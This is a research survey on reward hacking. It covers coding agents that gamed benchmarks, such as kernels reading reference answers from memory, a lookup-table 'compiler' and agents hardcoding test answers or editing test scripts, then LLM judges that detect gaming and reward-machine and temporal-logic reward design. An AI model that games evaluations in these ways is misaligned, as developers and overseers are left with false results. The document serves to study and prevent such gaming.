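Outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had avoided the correctness check. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana admitting that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". So readable code helped here, but only after it was public and people had reason to doubt the results.

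*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way a kernel could exploit memory. KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used, runs a correct reference program first and then the generated kernel. The kernel might be able to find the reference program's answer in memory and return it without doing the calculation. Someone reading the kernel's code would have to know that the evaluator runs the reference program first to see why this would work.

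In a follow-up from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it dropped to 1.49 times after they removed more than 80 tasks that they considered compromised.

Correct code can also produce a speed-up on a compromised task. Lange and colleagues print a kernel that runs 51 times faster than the reference at multiplying a matrix by a diagonal one, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The kernel multiplies each row by the corresponding diagonal entry. The code is good and gives the right answer for any input, but the comparison is misleading because the reference program does not use the same simplification.

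Two other KernelBench tasks show how close a valid simplification can be to an exploit:

| Task | Why the answer never changes in testing | Is a constant answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| mean(softmax(x)) | Softmax turns the inputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are | Yes, for inputs of the same size |
| relu(x − 2) | The test inputs are below 2, and relu turns negative numbers into 0 | No, it fails for x = 3 |

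A program that returns a constant would pass both tests. To tell from the code whether it was an exploit, a reader would need some mathematics and, for relu, would also have to know which inputs users will need. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats failures of this kind as a missing requirement. A kernel should work for every input shape it is declared to support, but the evaluator did not enforce this by testing shapes outside the test set.

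Later benchmarks still have to defend against gaming. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that some models called existing high-level operations instead of writing a kernel. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that some agents moved work to where the timer did not measure it, reused stored results or tampered with the test environment. Its evaluator now checks whether a program has changed the memory addresses of important functions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with kernels from Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each problem, it used the fastest kernel that passed a gaming detector.

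### Programs too long to review

A kernel is short enough for an expert to read. The reference programs for the 30 tasks in SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, are 1,500 to 110,000 lines long. Few developers would read that much code closely, so they rely on the tests. SpecBench's visible tests check single features, and its hidden tests check features in combination.

The fake compiler described earlier is an extreme case. The agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a real compiler, and stored their outputs in the fake compiler's table. When the fake compiler received a program, it calculated a short code from the text, looked up the output and wrote instructions to print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Anyone who opened the file would probably have realised that it was not a compiler.

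In the same run, the agent had already written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search compared only scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table. A person who read both programs would almost certainly have chosen the compiler.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. In one database program, the code for combining tables and the code for grouping rows each looked reasonable and passed its tests, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a combined table. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Reading the code is less helpful with this kind of fault, because the reader has to notice a missing connection between two parts.

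Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as reward hacking, although incompetence can also cause one. They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with a different, widely used set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that stores the word "hello" as a number. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs, so these failures look more like the result of an untested requirement than of an attempt to exploit the tests.

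Adding visible tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap for a database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler task and hardly changed for several others.

### Judges and held-out tests

A language model can also read the code and judge whether it games the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared such judges with held-out tests, which the agent never sees. They gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems, along with the test file and the script that ran it, so the agents could copy answers from the test file or change the tests instead of solving the problem. The researchers held out about 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

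On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear gaming was uncommon. OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers into its code in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%, while Google's Gemini CLI changed the test script in 0.7%. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contained errors, the agents wrote test answers into their code 22% to 44% of the time. These agents used models from 2025. In a separate comparison that included models from 2026, Gabor and colleagues found no clear overall trend over time.

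Held-out tests gave wrong results in both directions. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were gaming, three used a partial method that happened to suit the visible tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Claude Code also wrote three partial solutions that passed every visible and held-out test without solving the problem in general. Some attempts at gaming failed even the visible tests, so a study of only successful programs would miss them.

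The judges did better. GPT-5 reviewed 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which contained gaming. It missed two of the 12, both on a problem with an incorrect test, and wrongly flagged three other solutions. But 12 cases are too few to rank the better judges, and only about four of them came from problems with sound tests. People also checked only a sample of the solutions that no method had flagged, so the judges may have missed other cases of gaming.

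One false alarm shows how misleading code can look, even to a model that reads all of it. The tests for one problem required a different number of decimal places for each answer, with no clear pattern. Claude's program calculated the answer and then contained lines like this:

```
if abs(result - 33.4) < 1e-12:  print("33.4")
```

GPT-5 took this for a stored answer. Gabor and colleagues did not count it as gaming, because the program had already calculated the right number and used the stored value only to format it.

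Detection seems to be harder in longer tasks:

| Detector | What it had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in EvilGenie | Gaming in short contest programs | Missed 17% of cases and flagged 1% of honest solutions |
| GPT-5, in tests by METR, an AI evaluation organisation | Gaming in longer tasks | Missed 17% of cases and flagged 4.6% of honest runs |
| GPT-5.2, on a benchmark called TRACE | 54 kinds of gaming in 517 recorded runs | Found 63% |
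| Three specialised judges by Lange and colleagues | Errors in kernels, whether or not they were gaming | 73% to 82% accurate on sets of 30 kernels, half of them correct |

A small rate of false alarms can be a serious problem when gaming is rare. METR found gaming in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. In 1,000 runs at that rate, a judge with the error rates in the second row would find about 19 of the 23 cases but also flag about 45 honest runs. Someone would have to read all 64 flagged runs to tell them apart.

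Asking a model to review its own work is less reliable. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents improve kernels and contest programs, and counted it as reward hacking when the visible score improved but performance on a more realistic hidden measure did not. Having the agent review its search history for signs of exploitation after each improvement lowered the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% for kernels, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% for contest programs.

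## What can still be gamed in a reward machine?

In most of the cases so far, the policy was readable. Designers can also make the reward readable, for example by writing it as a reward machine, a small state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task and rewards it accordingly. The policy trained on it is often a neural network, so a reader can check what earns reward but not how the agent chooses its actions.

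### A reward with a memory

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by five parts:

- a finite set of states U
- a starting state u₀
- a set of terminal states F, which is empty for tasks that never end
- a function δ_u that gives the next state
- a function δ_r that gives the reward

Both functions take the current machine state u and the set σ of named events that are true at that step. A labelling function L works out these events from the raw state s, the action a and the resulting raw state s′. So each step of training runs as follows:

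σ = L(s, a, s′)
reward = δ_r(u, σ)
next machine state = δ_u(u, σ)

In the main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot reaches the coffee. The task ends with a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the office in the "has coffee" state, and with no reward if it steps on a decoration.

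This reward depends on the robot's history as well as its position, because arriving at the office counts only if the robot has already fetched the coffee. The machine's state, u, records whether the coffee has been fetched. A policy that receives both s and u therefore has all the information that determines the reward, and standard learning algorithms work. A reward machine's memory is finite, so it cannot count visits to a place without limit.

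Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that since someone has to program the reward, the learning algorithm can use its structure. After each step, one of their methods also calculates what that step would have earned in every other machine state, and learns from all the results. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee still learns the way there. When a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points, this method averaged nine laps by the end of training, while a standard algorithm without it did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps. An agent that learns faster from the machine will presumably also find exploits faster.

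The policies in these experiments were lookup tables for small grids and neural networks for everything else. One network had three layers of 1,024 units, while the reward machines it trained on had only a few states.

### The courier's paying loop

Suppose a courier robot collects parcels from a depot and pushes them through a slot into a locked box at a desk. The designer sets a reward of 5 for a delivery. Deliveries are rare early in training, so the designer adds a reward of 1 for picking up a parcel:

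```
state      events                       next state   reward
empty      picked_up                    carrying     1
carrying   delivered                    empty        5
carrying   dropped and not delivered    empty        0
```

Anything else leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing. A full delivery round takes 20 steps and earns 6, or 0.3 a step. But the robot can also pick up and drop the same parcel repeatedly, as in the earlier example. This loop takes two steps and earns 1, or 0.5 a step, so a robot that maximises its long-run reward will never deliver anything.

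The designer can find this loop before training starts. The machine is a graph in which each transition is an arrow with a reward attached. The designer removes the "delivered" arrow, because cycles that include a delivery are the intended behaviour. The designer then checks whether any remaining cycle has a positive total reward. In this machine, going from "empty" to "carrying" and back through "dropped" earns 1 + 0 = 1. Designers can use standard graph algorithms to run the same check on much larger machines, without a simulator or a trained policy.

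A penalty of 1 for each drop brings the loop's total reward to zero, which makes delivering the better choice. A penalty of 0.5 would also work in this building, because the loop would then yield only 0.25 per step. But in a larger building where a round takes more than 24 steps, the loop would again be the better choice. The machine contains no distances, so the designer can rule out the loop for every building only by making its total reward zero or less.

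Another repair would be to reward only the first pickup of each parcel. The machine would then need a separate state for each combination of parcels the robot has already picked up. Ten parcels would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and few people would want to read a machine that large.

Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, describe the same loop in a task where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Their reward is a short program that responds to events such as "pick up key", and the designer can leave the amounts blank. They point out that if dropping the key costs less than picking it up earns, the agent will do both repeatedly and ignore the goal. To prevent this, they require the two amounts to satisfy

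reward for picking up the key + reward for dropping it unused ≤ 0,

which is the courier's repair in general form. Zhou and Li present the loop as a hypothetical and do not report an agent that learned it. They also warn against large penalties. If closing the door costs too much, a half-trained agent may learn to stay away from the door altogether. A courier robot that loses 3 points for every drop might likewise learn to leave parcels alone, because it will drop most of them at first.

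### Shaping rewards that cancel

The repaired courier machine is an example of potential-based shaping, the method from the first section that prevents circling in games such as Coast Runners. Suppose the basic reward is 6 for a delivery and nothing for anything else. Give the "carrying" state a potential φ of 1 and the "empty" state a potential of 0. With the discount factor γ set to 1 for simplicity, the extra γφ(next state) − φ(current state) gives these rewards:

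| Transition | Basic reward | Extra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Deliver | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Drop | 0 | −1 | −1 |

These totals are the rewards in the repaired machine. If γ is 0.9, a pickup earns 0.9 and each further step with the parcel earns −0.1, because the extra also applies when the machine stays in the same state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding extras of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

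Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can trigger any event at will. They then work out the best possible return from each state and use the negative of that return as the potential. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 at the end.

Under the resulting rewards, a robot gains nothing by breaking a decoration, even though stepping on one earns an extra 0.9 before it has coffee and 1.0 afterwards. A robot that never fetches the coffee and never ends the task earns an extra 0.09 a step, which with discounting also totals 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. A robot that delivers the coffee collects discounted extras worth 0.9 as well, plus the real reward. But if training cuts each attempt off after a fixed number of steps and treats the cutoff as the end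 of the task, a robot that cannot finish in time would do better by stepping on a decoration.

Another of their methods gives bonuses without this protection. It trains a separate policy for each transition in the machine and rewards each policy for making its transition as soon as possible. The reward machine was correct, but this bonus was a poor proxy for it. In the running task, the policies reached each turning point at full speed and overshot it, so the robot completed about six laps instead of nine.

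Shaping also preserves any fault in the basic reward. If the best policy under that reward games the task, it remains the best policy after shaping.

### A camera that reports deliveries

Now suppose the courier's "delivered" event comes from a camera at the desk and fires whenever a parcel is in view. The robot can carry one parcel to the desk and earn 5 by putting it on the floor in front of the camera instead of in the box. It can then earn 1 by picking the parcel up and another 5 by putting it down again. Repeating these two steps earns 6 each time, or 3 per step, which is ten times what real deliveries earn per step.

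The search for paying cycles does not flag this loop, because it passes through the "delivered" arrow. A more sophisticated analysis of the machine would not help either. The machine receives only events, so any two behaviours that produce the same events earn the same reward. Apart from steps on which nothing happens, honest deliveries and the camera trick both produce

picked_up, delivered, picked_up, delivered, ...

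The designer can find the fault only by examining the camera, checking the box, or noticing that deliveries are two steps apart when a round of the building takes 20 steps.

The designer could limit false deliveries by adding an event for visiting the depot and requiring it before each pickup counts. The robot could then be rewarded for only one false delivery per trip. But it would still get no extra reward for putting the parcel in the box, so if leaving it on the floor saved a step, it would learn to do that.

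The lock on the box matters too, because without it the robot could take a parcel out and deliver it repeatedly, even if the detector were perfect. The reward machine would look the same with or without the lock.

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that event detectors work perfectly and call this assumption "unrealistic in many real world problems". They also say that reward machines do not in general prevent agents from finding unintended ways to earn reward, though reward machines may make it easier to specify tasks that unfold over time.

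### Random errors and errors worth seeking

Later research no longer assumes perfect detectors, but it mostly models their errors as random noise. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) gives each event its own sensor, with fixed rates of missed and false detections. These errors make the machine's current state uncertain, so the agent keeps a probability for each state.

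Agents can cope with a fair amount of this noise. In a later version of this work, Parac reports that when 90% of the noisy sensor's detections were right, agents with learned machines solved tasks about as well as agents with correct handwritten ones. At 80%, they still solved most tasks, but performance fell sharply on the task of visiting five places in order.

The courier example shows why a fault like the camera's is different. Suppose the "delivered" sensor is otherwise accurate but misfires at random on 1% of steps. The robot could pick up a parcel and wait for a false delivery. On average it would wait 100 steps, then need two more to put the parcel down and pick it up again, so it would earn 6 every 102 steps, or about 0.06 a step. Real deliveries earn about five times as much. Waiting would earn more only if the sensor misfired more often than once in 18 steps.

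A camera that is wrong about only one location in a hundred could do far more harm, because the robot can go to that location and stay there. The camera would be 99% accurate in a test with parcels in random places, but after training, nearly every delivery it reported would be false. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which a measure tracks success well until an agent optimises it strongly. It adds that a learned reward may be hackable if it has extreme values along even one dimension.

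Most experiments with noisy labels could not have revealed this kind of gaming, because the errors earned no reward. In an example from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It estimates a 60% chance that one cell of pyrite is gold. A simple method that treats any probability above 50% as certain would send the robot to the depot with pyrite. But the training reward depends on what the robot actually dug up, so the robot gets no reward for this mistake and has an incentive to unlearn it.

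*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents with correct labels, then corrupts the labels at random to measure the drop in performance. The agents never train on the corrupted labels, so they cannot learn to exploit them. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, studies an attacker who hides events from a trained agent. These errors are deliberate, but the attacker chooses them to make the agent fail.

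Parac's method comes closer to rewarding errors, because it calculates the training reward from the agent's beliefs about the machine's state, and the agent can become more confident in those beliefs without new evidence. In one example, a robot at the coffee machine is 65% sure that it has coffee. It stays there and gets the same reading twice more, and its confidence rises to 88% and then 96%, because the method treats each reading as independent. In principle, an agent could earn reward by standing wherever a detector is wrong. Parac reports that the overconfidence had little practical effect in the experiments.

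With several noisy sensors, small false beliefs also added up and could end an attempt before the robot had finished the task. Agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct handwritten one, because the belief that the task was complete built up more slowly in the learned machine. Parac describes these early endings as an obstacle to learning and does not report that agents caused them deliberately.

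One of Parac's tests used trained classifiers as detectors, as a real robot probably would. Their average F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false detections, ran from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Agents performed below their best with both the learned and the handwritten machine. The paper does not report whether any agent found a place where a classifier was reliably wrong.

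### What learned rewards inherit from their data

Designers can write a reward machine by hand, translate it from a temporal-logic formula or have an algorithm learn it. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) learn the machine and the policy together. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the machine and trains a policy on it. Whenever an episode's rewards contradict the guess, the algorithm stores the episode and looks for the smallest machine that fits all stored episodes. They prove that, with long enough episodes, this process converges to a machine that encodes the reward the agent actually receives.

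The learned machine therefore includes any fault in that reward. If the courier's original reward were buried in thousands of lines of code, the algorithm would eventually produce a machine with the pick-up-and-drop loop in it. A designer who could not find the loop in the code might see it in the machine. But the algorithm takes the events as given, so the machine would not reveal the camera's fault.

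A learned machine can also lack a step that the data never showed to be necessary. Parac imagines an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful episode includes both events, so the smallest machine that fits them rewards reaching the office, whether or not the robot got coffee. If somebody later opened a second door, a robot trained on this machine could collect the reward without the coffee. One remedy is to generate sequences that the machine would accept but the environment cannot produce, and use them as negative examples. The designer has to choose how long these sequences should be.

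A reward machine can also miss rare events when others are much more common. A randomly moving robot steps on decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. Without a correction for this imbalance, the first machines in Parac's experiments captured only the rule about avoiding decorations. The method also weighs accuracy against simplicity. In a worked example where the robot may finish at either of two places, adding the second place to the machine adds a complexity penalty of 6 points, while ignoring the episodes that end there adds a penalty of 5, so the method leaves the second place out.

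Wrong labels can make the task impossible to learn. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that carries coffee to an office and receives its reward, even though its sensors reported an obstacle at the coffee machine and an office in the wrong place. No reward machine can explain the rewards in terms of those labels. Their algorithm updates its estimates of the labels as the robot explores, and they prove that it eventually learns the task. The proof assumes that, after some point, the estimated labels are more likely than not to be right. A camera that always mistakes a parcel on the floor for a delivery would violate that assumption, however much data the robot collected.

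Zhou and Li use demonstrations to fill in the blank amounts in their reward programs. Their algorithm trains an agent on its best guess at the amounts, compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's, and shifts towards amounts that would make the two harder to tell apart. An agent that kept picking up and dropping a key would look very different from an expert, so the comparison discourages the loop. This may be why the method still worked on a small version of the key task without any constraints on the amounts, though it learned more slowly. Reducing the number of demonstrations from ten to one made no difference in the two easier tasks, but in the hardest task performance dropped sharply with fewer than six.

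Demonstrations would not solve the problem with the courier's camera. The expert would put every parcel in the box, and the "delivered" event would correctly fire each time. The algorithm might detect that a robot that triggers the event without delivering behaves differently from the expert. But it can change only the size of the reward for "delivered", and any amount that rewards the expert's deliveries also rewards the false ones.

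### Has an agent gamed one?

There seems to be no published case of an agent gaming a reward machine. This absence is only weak evidence that reward machines resist gaming, because the usual test tasks leave little to exploit. Most give a single reward for completing a short sequence of events, so an agent can't repeat a loop to collect more reward, and their event detectors are usually either perfect or wrong at random.

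In their wider collection of reward hacking examples, Dharna and colleagues separate cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, though they acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. The courier's pick-up-and-drop loop belongs to the first group, and the designer can fix it by editing the reward machine. The camera trick fits better in the second, because the fix is to improve the camera.

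An experiment by Zhou and Li may be the closest to a real case of gaming a reward program. They filled in the program's unspecified reward amounts with random values that satisfied all the constraints, then trained agents with the resulting rewards in a large maze of locked rooms. They measured success by the environment's own reward for picking up a target ball. The agents learned at a competitive rate at first, but their success tended to decline as training continued, which did not happen with reward amounts learned from demonstrations. The agents could have been learning to exploit the random amounts, but unstable training could also explain the decline, and Zhou and Li do not describe what the agents were doing.

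The coffee task could test this directly. An experimenter could add one location where the detector wrongly reports "office", calculate the reward from the detector's output, and count how often the coffee reaches the real office. A comparison group trained with the same number of false reports, scattered at random, would show how much of the harm comes from the agent seeking them out.

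## What is lost when a temporal-logic formula is turned into a reward?

The courier robot could collect reward by picking up and dropping a parcel because a designer had to assign a number to each event. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) contains no such numbers. "Always eventually deliver" is true of an endless run exactly when the deliveries never stop. The aim is a policy with the highest probability of making the formula true. But standard learning algorithms maximise sums or averages of numbers, so the formula first has to be turned into a reward. Even if the formula specifies exactly what the designer wants, the best policy for that reward may violate the formula.

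### From formula to policy

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the events of a run and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that each combined state records both the robot's situation and the automaton's state.
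3. Attach rewards to transitions in the combined system, so that a high reward roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Run a standard algorithm, such as Q-learning, to find a policy.

According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most approaches still learn in a combined system of this kind. The third step needs the most care because an endless run has no final transition, so acceptance has to depend on what happens infinitely often. A Büchi automaton marks some transitions as accepting and accepts a run that takes such transitions infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs, each made up of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions eventually stop and the good ones keep occurring.

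A reward can depend on how frequently a policy takes accepting transitions, while the formula requires only that it keep taking them. Suppose one policy is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. A second policy has a 0.5 probability of entering a run in which it takes one at every step, and otherwise never satisfies the formula. The first policy is better by the formula because it satisfies it with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the second. But if each accepting transition earns one point, the first policy averages only 0.1 points per step and the second averages 0.5.

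### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, took their rewards directly from a Rabin automaton. For each pair, they defined a reward function that is positive for good transitions, negative for bad ones and zero for the rest. They said they had proved that the method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever one exists. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted this with a grid of four cells:

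```
start    A
B        forbidden
```

The robot can rest or go. "Go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula requires the robot to settle in A forever or in B forever, and never to enter the forbidden cell:

(eventually always A or eventually always B) and always not forbidden

The best policy is to go once and then rest. The robot lands in A or B, and either is acceptable, so the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

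The Rabin automaton has one pair for A and one for B, so the method offers two reward functions. Under the reward for A, settling in B counts as a failure. A robot that lands in B therefore does better to go again, which takes it back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the forbidden cell with probability p. If x is its chance of ending up in A, then

x = p + (1 − p)(1 − p)x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

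The same calculation for the other reward gives 1/(1 + p). When p = 1/2, both equal 2/3. Whichever reward the designer picks, the best policy for it enters the forbidden cell in a third of runs, although another policy never does. Checking the formula would not reveal this problem.

Rewarding both A and B would solve the problem in this grid, but not in general. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) explain why in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the robot can move freely between A and B. Staying forever in either one satisfies the formula, so a faithful reward must make both policies optimal. Under discounted or average reward, a policy that tosses a coin between two optimal policies at every step is also optimal. But a robot following that policy moves between A and B forever, which violates the formula. So for some Rabin automata, no reward that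 depends only on the automaton's state can be faithful in every environment.

The 2018 paper also gives a counterexample with a single accepting condition, so choosing between pairs is not the only difficulty. The robot must avoid a blue cell and keep returning to green ones. One action guarantees this, while another succeeds only with probability p. After a success, the robot collects rewards twice as often, so the risky action has the higher average reward when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.9, the policy that maximises reward violates the formula in a tenth of runs.

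### Early reward or lasting satisfaction

Discounting makes matters worse, because it gives most of the weight to the first part of a run. Take the formula "always eventually deliver" and a reward of 1 for each delivery. A "sprint" policy delivers at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, which drains the battery for good. A "steady" policy leaves time for recharging and delivers every 20 steps forever. With full weight on the first step, their discounted returns are:

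| Policy | Probability of satisfying the formula | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 1.41 | 3.57 |
| Steady | 1 | 0.15 | 4.54 |

Raising the discount factor γ to 0.99 corrects the ranking here. But if a bigger battery allowed ten quick deliveries instead of four, the sprint would earn 7.74 and come out ahead again.

Alur and colleagues prove that, even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal", every discounted reward favors a worse policy in some environment. This holds even if the reward depends on the entire history. For any such reward and discount factor, they can choose transition probabilities under which one policy is certain to reach the goal but takes so long that discounting removes most of the reward, and a policy less likely to reach the goal earns more. The designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so cannot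 tell whether a given discount factor is high enough.

### Turning the formula into a target

As one part of a two-part repair in 2018, Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has accepting transitions but no bad ones to avoid. This automaton must allow some limited guessing to express every LTL formula. In the grid, the guess could be "from now on, always A" or "from now on, always B". The policy makes the guess as an extra action, so the robot can move once, see where it landed and then guess correctly. A wrong guess gains nothing, because every run the automaton accepts satisfies the formula.

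The second part replaces repeated rewards with a single target. At each accepting transition, the run jumps to an added end state with probability 1 − ζ and continues normally with probability ζ. Training maximises the probability of reaching the end state. A policy that makes k accepting transitions and then no more reaches it with probability

1 − ζ^k,

while a policy that keeps making them reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are. With ζ = 0.5, the four-delivery sprint reaches the end state with probability 0.94 and the steady policy with probability 1. With ζ = 0.99, the sprint's probability falls to 0.04.

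If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right ranking. Otherwise ζ has to be large enough. Suppose the steady robot breaks down before its first delivery in 20% of runs, so that its probability is 0.8. With ζ = 0.5, the sprint would now win, 0.94 to 0.8. Hahn and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

(1 − ζ) · f < d.

Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions any policy makes before it settles into its final pattern, and d is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. In this example f is 4 and d is 0.8, so any ζ above 0.8 works. As Alur and colleagues point out, the safe value of ζ depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and in practice people choose a large one.

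The theorem applies to exact optima, which a learning algorithm only estimates. Hahn and colleagues tested this with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions until it ends in a loop without any, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting loop. The second chain satisfies the formula with certainty, so in theory any ζ should work. But after 20,000 training episodes at low values of ζ, Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values. The resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ approached 1, the probability of satisfying the formula jumped to 1. The drawback of a high ζ is that at 0.99, a run makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the target.

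Another approach, from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin et al., 2023), is to discount only when the run visits an accepting state, not for the time between visits. *DeepLTL* (2024) describes the same technique for finding the policy most likely to satisfy a formula. With γ = 0.9, four deliveries are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 3.1, and endless deliveries are worth 9 however far apart they are. These values are 9 times the probabilities of reaching the end state with ζ = γ, so this method also needs a high enough γ when no policy can satisfy the formula with certainty.

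### A translation without a parameter to guess

Alur and colleagues left open whether any translation could preserve optimal policies without knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) presents one that does. The translation uses average reward and a reward machine, the kind of finite-state machine that the courier's designer wrote by hand.

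A car that should visit a petrol station exactly once illustrates why the reward needs memory. After the visit, the car drives around the same loop forever. A car that never visits the station drives around that loop too, so without memory both receive the same average reward. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

For other formulas, Le and colleagues' machine searches for loops that would satisfy the formula if the robot repeated them forever. It assigns one action to each state in the loop, gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows the loop, and stops giving rewards if the robot does anything else. Rewarding the robot for being anywhere from which it could satisfy the formula would not be enough. Suppose a robot has to visit a depot infinitely often, and can either wait in the hall or walk to the depot and back. If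 every step in this area earned 1, a robot that waited in the hall forever would get the maximum reward without visiting the depot.

Because the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition the robot has made and updates its loops when the robot makes a new one. Le and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. A policy within some margin of the highest average reward is within the same margin of the highest satisfaction probability.

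This requires a much larger machine. With only 20 possible transitions, the machine could have recorded any of over a million sets of them. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine need be no larger than the formula's automaton. Otherwise, nobody could check the reward by reading it, the way the courier's designer could, so the designer has to read the formula and rely on the proof for the rest.

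This machine also has to read the environment's states as well as named events. Alur and colleagues had already proved that no machine that reads only events can be faithful to "infinitely often" in every environment under average reward, because an event can keep happening forever at such long intervals that it hardly affects the average.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives a simpler translation, but only for formulas that stay true whatever happens in a finite stretch at the beginning, such as "always eventually deliver". Its guarantees assume that the robot can get from any state to any other. This assumption rules out irreversible mistakes like the sprint's dead battery, which cause much of the trouble with discounting.

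### How much training is enough?

A faithful reward is not enough to determine when to stop training. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that does not depend on the environment's transition probabilities. They proved that this is possible only if one can always determine within a fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies the formula. "Deliver within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver" and "always stay safe" do not.

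Their argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. The robot starts in a waiting room with two buttons. In the first environment, each press of the left button opens the way to the goal with probability p, and each press of the right button drops the robot into a dead end with probability p. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. Otherwise a press does nothing. Until the robot has seen one of these outcomes, it can only guess which button to keep pressing, and a wrong guess lowers its chance of ever reaching the goal from 1 to 0. To keep the risk of failure below δ, it needs at least

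N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh and of Hahn, and found that the number of samples needed did rise steeply as p fell.

Safety formulas are just as sensitive to rare events. If a corridor carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fall at each step, a robot that walks it forever is certain to fall eventually, so its probability of satisfying "always stay safe" is 0. With a reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99, the same risk would lower the expected return by only about 0.01%. Even if the formula is kept as the objective, a short simulation would probably show no falls, so training may never produce the evidence needed to learn to avoid the corridor.

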